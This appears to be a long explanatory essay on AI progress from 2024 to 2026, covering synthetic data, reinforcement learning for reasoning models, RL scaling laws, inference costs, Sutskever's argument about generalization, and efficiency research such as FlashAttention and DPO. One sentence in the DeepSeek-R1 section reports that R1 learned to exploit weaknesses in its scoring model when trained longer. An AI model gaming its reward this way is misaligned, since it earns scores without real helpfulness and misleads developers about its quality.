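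Training on rewritten versions of real documents seems to give a gain beyond that of ensembling. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members also trained on rewritten documents lowered loss by at least a further 0.12. Training on a model's own unprompted text brought no such extra gain.

It is less clear whether rewriting helps large models. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which it sped up pretraining by 3 to 10 times. But in their own experiments, rewriting clearly beat plain repetition only for models below about 50 million parameters, and they predict that it will be ineffective for models with 7 billion or more. Those models would be more than ten times the size of the largest one they tested. They also used a single model with 1.7 billion parameters for all the rewriting, and a stronger one might produce better results.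 OpenAI had much stronger models but was still disappointed, because synthetic data made Orion too much like earlier models, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

Some researchers have trained models on artificial data before training them on language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that this can help when there is little text and the artificial data gets extra compute. When total compute is fixed, using it all on ordinary text works at least as well, even if the model has to reread the same 100 million tokens.

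Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. A program can run code or test the answer to a mathematics problem and discard the failures, so the next model learns from better work than the previous one typically produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers trained reasoning models on millions of self-generated chains of reasoning whose steps they could verify. Creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses can't be checked this way, and according to the report, errors in these areas could still compound across generations of models.

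## 2024 to 2026: gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also train a model on checkable problems without collecting written solutions. They let the model try each problem many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. OpenAI built o1 this way and announced it in September 2024, two months before the first reports of Orion's troubles. OpenAI described the method only in outline, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe for a comparable model, R1.

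### How developers train a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, without the usual stage of training on human-written answers. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as math and programming, with its reasoning first and its final answer at the end. A simple program gave credit for final answers that matched the known ones or code that passed test cases. It also gave credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

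Next, the training program compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − average score for the question) / (standard deviation of those scores)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, with limits on how much the model can change in one update. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

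R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches. After 8,200 steps the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

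R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a later RL stage in which another model scored how helpful the answers were. DeepSeek used those scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training R1 learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring model. RL can run much longer when a program can check the answer.

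### The jump in scores

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 50.6% to 77.3%. The MMLU score rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%, though there was little room for improvement. On some language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

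OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for RL and one against the compute used to answer. Both showed roughly straight lines with compute on a logarithmic axis, the same log-linear pattern that Microsoft AI reported. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a line is hard to distinguish from what brute force would produce. Some of OpenAI's results look like brute force. A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points in an international contest when allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. But o1 scored 74% on AIME without picking the best of many tries.

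The change also appears in measures that cover many companies. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the release of o1-preview, against 6 for models that do not reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to this index and three other measures. One of the three was the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of math scores, a pair of straight lines fit best. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast.

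The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on that kind of work. The data from before reasoning models also cover only about a year. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on math and programming, where RL works best, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

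The industry-wide trend also differs from the trends at individual companies. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a series of short posts that was still running in November 2026, separated the ECI scores by company and found that the 2024 break appeared only in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025. This fits the view that a particular change in training caused the break, since better chips or more investment would probably have helped both companies at around the same time.

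OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Better text prediction therefore can't explain the difference. At 6 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken nearly four years, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o. Lorica credits RL with much of the gain, but o3 also uses far more tokens to answer.

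The gains from RL and from longer answers are hard to separate, because a model has to learn to use the extra tokens. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate them by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that was probably its starting point. With answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long.

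### A scaling law with a ceiling

For pretraining, developers had formulas that predicted what more compute would bring. For RL they mostly had separate reports on individual models, until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta to look for a formula. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

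*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute used for RL, *R*₀ is the share solved before RL, and *A* is the ceiling that the share approaches. *M* is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Take a made-up model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with *M* at 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* at 1:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Problems solved | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
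|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23.6% | |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 200,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

The middle of this curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the steady gains that OpenAI and Microsoft AI reported do not rule out an eventual ceiling on performance.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. But these forecasts cover less than a threefold increase in compute, and each is based on the early part of the run it predicts, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from separate, far smaller runs. A developer can use the RL formula to judge early on whether a run is worth finishing, but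 nobody has shown that it can forecast a frontier run from a university's experiments.

The group also compared training recipes. Most changes affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling itself. For example, the software that writes the answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did best with little compute had lower ceilings than their rivals, so choosing a method by its current score in a short test can be a mistake. Khatri and colleagues could often spot this early by fitting the whole curve.

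The ceiling in the formula applies to one model and one set of problems. According to a summary of the same experiments in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the larger model matched the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute and then passed them. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, though the model improved more slowly at first. A company whose RL gains are leveling off can therefore start again from a better pretrained model. Later work, such as the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), examines how best to use the compute for sampling answers.

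### Ord's case that cheap RL gains are ending

In November 2025, Ord used OpenAI's two graphs of o1 to argue that extra RL compute brings much smaller gains than extra inference compute. On the inference graph, 100 times the compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. On the RL graph, the same increase raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. A later graph, which added o3, showed a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, again about 16 points each. By this estimate, it takes about 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute.

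Companies could ignore this while RL was a tiny part of training. Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage of R1-Zero at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The table shows what each tenfold increase does to the whole training budget:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
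|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought its rivals were close behind. He thought reasoning ability might make another jump or two before further increases in RL compute became expensive. He also estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute. He based this on his own ratio and on earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute.

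In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information RL provides per token. In pretraining, every token has a right answer, which provides up to 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens and receive only one result, success or failure. The result provides at most one bit, and less if it was predictable. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets 0.47 bits per result on average. RL therefore provides less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and less than a millionth if an attempt runs to a million tokens.

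Ord acknowledges that these figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn. Grading partial success would supply more information, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, learning whether a proof works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that the main drawback of RL is that models improve a lot on the tasks developers train them on but much less on other tasks. The flat WeirdML trend fits this, although a single benchmark with a short history is weak evidence.

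Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on graphs whose original versions had no numbers on the compute axis. (Ord found a version with relative numbers, and it matched his reading.) The slope also depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total, and developers have probably found better methods and training problems since.

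Even if Ord's slope is right, RL could keep improving models after it uses as much compute as pretraining. RL compute could then grow only as fast as the whole training budget, which has been growing about fivefold a year. At 16 points for each tenfold increase, that would still add about 11 points a year on a test like AIME, in the middle of the curve. The extra boost from starting with little RL compute would end, but it hadn't visibly worn off a year later, since Epoch AI's November 2026 figures still show the top ECI score rising in a straight line. Pretraining also sped up at OpenAI in early 2026, though, so RL may not account for all of that rise.

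### The cost of longer answers

A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If better results depend on ever longer answers, models might become too expensive to use. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used a METR graph to estimate what models cost per hour of the human work they replace. At their most economical, models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, near the limit of what o3 could do, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

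Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the graph covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive model.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replies that a higher cost per task doesn't show that a model has become less economical. Longer tasks also take people more time, so the useful measure is the model's cost as a share of the human cost. If one model costs $1 for a one-hour task and a later one costs $8 for an eight-hour task, the cost has risen eightfold, but both cost less than 1% of what a person paid $120 an hour would. A gain brings a company closer to the point where the model stops being worth using only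 if it raises that share.

Redwood's essay illustrates the argument with invented data and offers only a suspicion that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. METR's published data support that suspicion. When frontier models succeeded at tasks near the limit of their time horizon, they typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share did not rise from one model to the next. Ord's method gives much higher figures because it divides the budget needed for the longest tasks by the length of a shorter task. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the 3% too low, but that bias would have to grow over time to hide a rising trend.

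Costs also fall after a model first reaches a given level of performance. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs usually fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones are often more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly. The evidence so far favors Redwood on whether recent progress is affordable, but Ord's point that companies pay for inference with every use still matters for tasks where a model needs thousands of attempts.

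### Was this scaling or a new idea?

*o1 a technical primer* presents o1 as the next step in Sutton's bitter lesson, because o1 learned through reinforcement learning to search for an answer within its own reasoning. On this view, OpenAI had found another way to use compute, and scaling continued.

That describes what happened after o1 better than it describes o1. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI changed what the model learned from and how it answered, which was a change of method rather than scaling. Going from o1 to o3, with about ten times the RL compute, was mostly scaling. Developers needed a new method to get the faster trend and then more compute to stay on it. Models that do not reason were still improving, though more slowly, so it's too strong to say that the new method rescued scaling.

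R1-Zero also bears on Sutskever's claim that new ideas need little compute. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours to show that RL alone could teach a model to reason at length, but the model it started from had taken roughly 2.7 million to pretrain. Few groups could have trained that model themselves. DeepSeek then released R1 for anyone to download, and groups with far smaller budgets soon imitated it at low cost.

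## November 2025: the case that scaling continues while something is missing

By late 2025, reinforcement learning had given companies a second way to turn compute into better models. Sutskever agreed that it worked but thought it left the main problem unsolved. He explained why in his interview with Patel, published on 25 November, and in a post on X within the next three days.

In the interview he divides the recent past into an "age of research", from 2012 to 2020, and an "age of scaling", from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. In the first, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. GPT-3 and the scaling laws then gave companies a recipe for improving models by buying more chips and data. Companies liked it because the improvement was assured, whereas research might find nothing new. Everyone followed the same recipe, he says, until there were more companies than ideas.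 He expects a return to tinkering, this time with big computers.

Sutskever's dates for the ages of research and scaling are loose. AlphaGo Zero, which took an enormous training run, falls in his age of research, and o1, which depended on a change of method, falls in his age of scaling. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on the dates. He thinks that scaling will keep helping, that models will still generalize much worse than people, and that fixing this will take a new idea.

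### The interview and the post

The wording only partly supports The Decoder's reading of the post as a retreat. In the interview, Sutskever predicted that what companies are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out", which sounds like a stall. In the next sentence, he said it would continue to improve but would not be "it". When Patel later asked what he meant by the current approach stalling out, Sutskever accepted the phrase and said the companies would all come to look very similar, though they might still have "stupendous revenue".

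In the post he wrote that progress won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. Although he withdrew the word "stall," he predicted in both versions that models will keep getting better but that the current methods will never produce a system that can learn as well as a person. He told Patel he expected such a system in 5 to 20 years.

The first claim, that scaling continues while something is missing, is hard to refute in this form because rising scores fit it and critics can blame any remaining failure on the missing ingredient. It is testable only because Sutskever identifies that ingredient as reliable generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned in situations unlike those one learned from.

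### High scores and elementary mistakes

Part of his evidence was that the models of 2025 did very well on hard tests but had far less economic impact than their scores suggested. They also made strange mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first bug.

Sutskever suspects that RL contributes to this. Developers choose which problems to train on, and they want good scores on launch day, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solving every known problem and memorizing every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but even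 more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

The economic evidence is weak because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology, so AI's impact would lag behind its abilities even if models generalized perfectly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan similarly expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

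The mistakes are better evidence, and researchers can now measure them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

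Much of that drop can come from a small, steady error rate. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time. That error rate still matters to a company that wants to run a process thousands of times without supervision, but it isn't a sign of a separate, deeper weakness.

The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if reviewers found the failure absurd. They selected these questions in May and June 2026, and by November the best models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so some of what looks like poor generalization may be difficulty perceiving images.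 Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The developers used to say on its website that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that out. Elementary mistakes were good evidence for Sutskever's view in 2025. In the year since, companies have made them much rarer without announcing any new principle of learning.

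### What a child hears and what a model reads

Sutskever's stronger argument is that people need little experience to learn. A teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each attempt. By age 15, he says, a person has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. The teenager knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make.

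The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest to train language models on about as much language as a child gets, estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is between 130,000 and 470,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

The ratio exaggerates the gap in one respect, because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry, programming and several languages, and no 12-year-old has learned all of that. A fairer comparison comes from BabyLM, a contest whose main track limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, much of it from children's books, dialogue and transcribed speech. Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and colleagues, who ran the first contest in 2023, reported that the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words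 when both took the contest's own mix of tests. Those tests mostly covered grammar and the understanding of short texts, so an ordinary neural network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters growing up. Nobody has shown that it can learn to reason or hold a sensible conversation from so few.

The 2023 winner also trained on its text hundreds of times, for a total of tens of billions of words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organizers later limited entrants to ten passes. In the 2024 contest, they found a strong relationship between the compute an entry used and its average score, even though the amount of text was fixed. Extra compute can therefore make up for some missing data, which supports the view that scaling will be enough.

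Researchers who tried to copy how children learn had less success. Many entries in 2023 used a curriculum, which moves from simple to harder text, and most gained little or nothing. In 2024, no entry that added pictures beat the organizers' baseline models.

That second result bears on the common objection that children also see. Yann LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has received around 10¹⁴ bytes, more than the 6 × 10¹³ bytes of text in Llama 3's training set. By this count, children aren't short of data. But much of what the eyes send is redundant, and children born blind still learn to talk. Visual input probably explains some of the gap in common sense about physical objects, and less of the gap in language.

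Evolution might explain the rest. Sutskever accepts that it may have given people a great deal of help with seeing and moving, which weakens the example of the teenage driver. He remembers that at five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have "better machine learning, period".

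One reply to this good argument is that people designed programming languages and mathematical notation for other people to learn, and both draw on older abilities such as language, planning and a sense of space. A student may be applying these inherited abilities to a new subject. If so, some of the human advantage comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and developers can't reproduce that part with a better learning rule alone.

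### What the missing idea might be

Sutskever hints that the remedy may involve value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going. In the simplest kind of RL, the model learns nothing from an attempt until a grader has scored the finished answer. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. Sutskever suggests that emotions play this part in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

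Sutskever expects the value function to make RL more efficient, but says it isn't the missing idea. He thinks developers could get the same results without one, only more slowly. He says the more basic problem is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He has opinions about the principle that would fix this, but told Patel that circumstances prevented him from discussing them.

Sutskever says the existence of people proves that a machine can learn this way. It proves that some physical system can, but not that anyone will find the method soon or that it will run on little compute. He himself mentions that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make things harder. If they do, something would still be missing, but part of it would be compute.

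### Whether scale and RL would close the gap

One reply to Sutskever is that nothing is missing except more of the same. Larger models do learn more from each token, and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how much more. Chinchilla read 1.4 trillion tokens, and limits on its size and data together added 0.157 to its loss. A model of unlimited size has no penalty for size, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.157:

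2085.43/*D*^0.3658 = 0.157

*D* ≈ 190 billion tokens

By this formula, making the model infinitely large would cut the text it needs by a factor of about seven. In Kim and colleagues' best extrapolation, unlimited compute and better methods cut it by a factor of about five. Even if the true gap between children and models were a hundred times smaller than the word counts suggest, it would still be over a thousandfold. The formula may fail so far outside its range, and minimizing loss on web text is a different goal from a child's. Still, adding parameters alone seems very unlikely to produce a model that learns language from as few words as a child does.

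People who expect scaling to be enough can answer that this is the wrong comparison, because a model only has to learn language from scratch once. Patel raised the idea that pretraining stands in for evolution, or for a person's first 15 years or so. On that view, the relevant measure is how quickly a trained model learns something new, and the evidence on this has moved against Sutskever. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and finished most levels in fewer actions than the typical human tester. By September 2026, it was wrong to say that models needed thousands of examples to learn anything new.

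A person who learns a game remembers it the next day, but a model's parameters don't change while it plays, so it loses what it works out unless the surrounding software saves notes. Sutskever stresses the importance of learning continually, as people do. He points out that a human isn't an "AGI" in the usual sense, because any one person lacks most skills and learns them on the job. He imagines a superintelligence as being like a very able 15-year-old who is sent out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

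Patel also described closing the gap by adding more RL problems. If a model trained on contests has poor judgment about large programs, developers can train it on large programs. This has worked well so far, and a company with enough graders could cover a great deal of paid work. But Patel also asked why winning contests doesn't already make a model a more tasteful programmer. If each skill needs its own graders, the cost of building them grows with the number of skills, and some skills have no obvious grader. A system that generalized as people do would need far fewer graders.

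### The Riemann hypothesis and work that nobody can grade

Another reply is that models do learn inefficiently, but that this doesn't matter. If they can do research anyway, they can solve the problems people care about, including how to build a better learner.

The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sharply limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines long, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical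 library endorsed it the day after the announcement. Kelly and colleagues also mention that OpenAI used AI to make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and checked that work formally.

These results are hard to reconcile with the analogy of the two students, which suggests that a model drilled on known problems will do well in contests but disappoint in a career. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for 167 years is among the clearest examples of success in a mathematical career.

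Alpöge's account is still compatible with Sutskever's view, however. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge guided the search, moving from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge therefore supplied much of the judgment about where to look, which Sutskever thinks drilled models lack. Also, few people had much idea why the theorem is true. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still needed a full mathematical explanation for human readers. Five days is very little time to write one, so its absence is weak evidence about what Claude can do.

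Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well, because a computer can check every proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks that can be verified this way and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

If models generalized as well as people do, practice on checkable problems should also improve their judgment elsewhere, and models would tend to improve at both kinds of task together. A widening gap therefore supports Sutskever's view, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that developers put most of their RL into problems that have graders. That would widen the gap however well models generalized. Researchers also measure open-ended work badly, for the same reason that developers find it hard to train on, so some progress there may go unrecorded.

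Whether the gap matters then depends partly on whether AI research is a checkable task or an open-ended one, and it has features of both. A training run produces a loss or a score that anyone can check, so models can repeatedly test small changes to a method. Deciding which strange idea deserves a month of compute is much closer to open-ended work. But this reply concedes more to Sutskever than it seems to. Someone who expects AI systems to discover a better way of learning agrees with him that a better way exists and that companies don't have it yet, and disagrees only about who will find it.

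### Whether a small company can prove it

Sutskever supports his case for SSI by noting that AlexNet and the Transformer were built with little compute. He adds that o1's reasoning was not the most compute-heavy work in the world either. He also argues that SSI's rivals have less to spend on research than their total budgets suggest. He says they have to serve customers and pay engineers and salespeople, much of their research goes into product features, and they split the rest among many projects.

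As a rough estimate, SSI would have had $1 billion a year if it had spread its $3 billion over three years. OpenAI would have to split the $5 billion to $6 billion a year that Patel cited for experiments equally among five or six lines of work before SSI had as much for its one. Large labs do run at least that many, so the claim is plausible. But a large lab, unlike SSI, can also move its compute to a single line once that line looks promising.

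Sutskever told Patel that a company doing something truly different doesn't need the largest scale to prove it. The size of the gap in sample efficiency supports this better than the argument he gave. In a small test, a 20% cut in compute is hard to tell from luck, but it would be obvious if a method learned from 100 million words what others learn from 100 billion. One pass through 100 million words with a 100-million-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a sixth of what AlexNet used, so the largest labs have no advantage in running such a test.

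That is also evidence against his view. The test takes so little compute that hundreds of researchers can run it, and BabyLM has invited them to every year since 2023. They have found useful improvements, but none close to a thousandfold. Either the idea is very hard to think of, or its benefit appears only in larger models or in kinds of learning other than reading text. If it appears only in other kinds of learning, a small lab needs a different test, and perhaps more compute.

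SSI's conduct since the interview can support either view. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia that will increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. SSI had already raised $7 billion and had no revenue. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so.

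This fits what he told Patel if SSI found and tested its idea on the old budget and now wants to exploit it. Nvidia invested after getting rare access to SSI's secret research, so he may have convinced at least one well-informed outsider without the largest computers. But Nvidia had other reasons to invest. 余 notes that SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and the deal brought a famous customer over to Nvidia's. SSI may instead have needed ten times the compute because its smaller experiments hadn't settled the question. Either way, a company that has raised $7 billion and wants $5 billion more is poor evidence that research is possible on a small budget. At most, it suggests that a company can do such research with less money than the largest labs have.

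In August, SSI seemed close to releasing a model that the public could judge. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) linked his remark to SSI. The article also linked SSI to an unverified rumor that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said that SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also reported that a launch might be close.

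No release appears to have followed by early December. Up to August SSI had published no research, and Sutskever had described the missing principle only in outline. If SSI does release a model, the most informative test will be how much practice it needs to learn an unfamiliar job and how much it remembers afterwards. A high score on an existing benchmark would be much less informative, because the large labs' models already score highly.

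## 2020 to 2026: what small budgets produced beside the large models

SSI has kept its research secret, so published work is better evidence of what a small budget can achieve. Since 2022, university researchers and contestants in an online speed contest have found a faster way to compute attention, a simpler way to train models on human preferences and a better optimizer. Companies have used all three in large models. Two other well-known results, s1 and the Tiny Recursive Model, are weaker evidence of what research with little compute can do.

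### A faster way to compute attention

A Transformer calculates a weight for every pair of tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million pairs, and GPUs used to write those weights to their main memory and read them back. GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they move data in and out of that memory, so they spent much of the time waiting for data.

Tri Dao and four colleagues, mostly at Stanford, avoided this in *FlashAttention* (2022). Their program splits the text into blocks that fit in a small, fast memory on the chip and finishes with each block before it loads the next. The difficulty is that softmax divides every weight by a total over all the tokens, and the program doesn't know that total until the last block. It therefore keeps a running total *t* and the largest score so far, *m*. After each block it updates the largest score to *m*′ and rescales the total:

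*t* ← *t* × e^(*m* − *m*′) + (sum of e^(score − *m*′) over the new block)

It rescales its running sum of values in the same way, so the result matches the old method's except for rounding. In a test on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, the new method did 13% more arithmetic but moved only a ninth as much data, and it ran almost six times as fast. Training a small GPT-2 from start to finish on eight GPUs took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days for the fastest alternative tested.

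Meta used part of the code to train its first LLaMA models in 2023. The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, added the method to it the same year. Companies could adopt the method without a large test run because it doesn't change what the model computes. It makes the existing design cheaper to run but doesn't address the poor generalization that Sutskever wants to fix.

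### Training on preferences without reinforcement learning

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. In the original method, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to score well with the reward model while staying close to its starting version. The method is hard to tune and requires several models in memory at once.

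Rafael Rafailov and five colleagues at Stanford found a way to skip the reward model and the RL, which they described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from a known result. If the RL stage worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would be

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × e^(reward/β)

P₀ is the starting model's probability and β sets how close the new model must stay to it. Solving for the reward gives

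reward = β × log(P(answer)/P₀(answer)) + constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when people compare two answers to the same prompt. This leaves a formula for the chance that they prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log(P(A)/P₀(A)) − log(P(B)/P₀(B)))))

If β is 0.1, and training has made A ten times as probable as it was and B a tenth as probable, the formula gives a 61% chance that people prefer A. If they did prefer A, the training program changes the parameters to raise this figure, much as pretraining makes the correct next token more probable.

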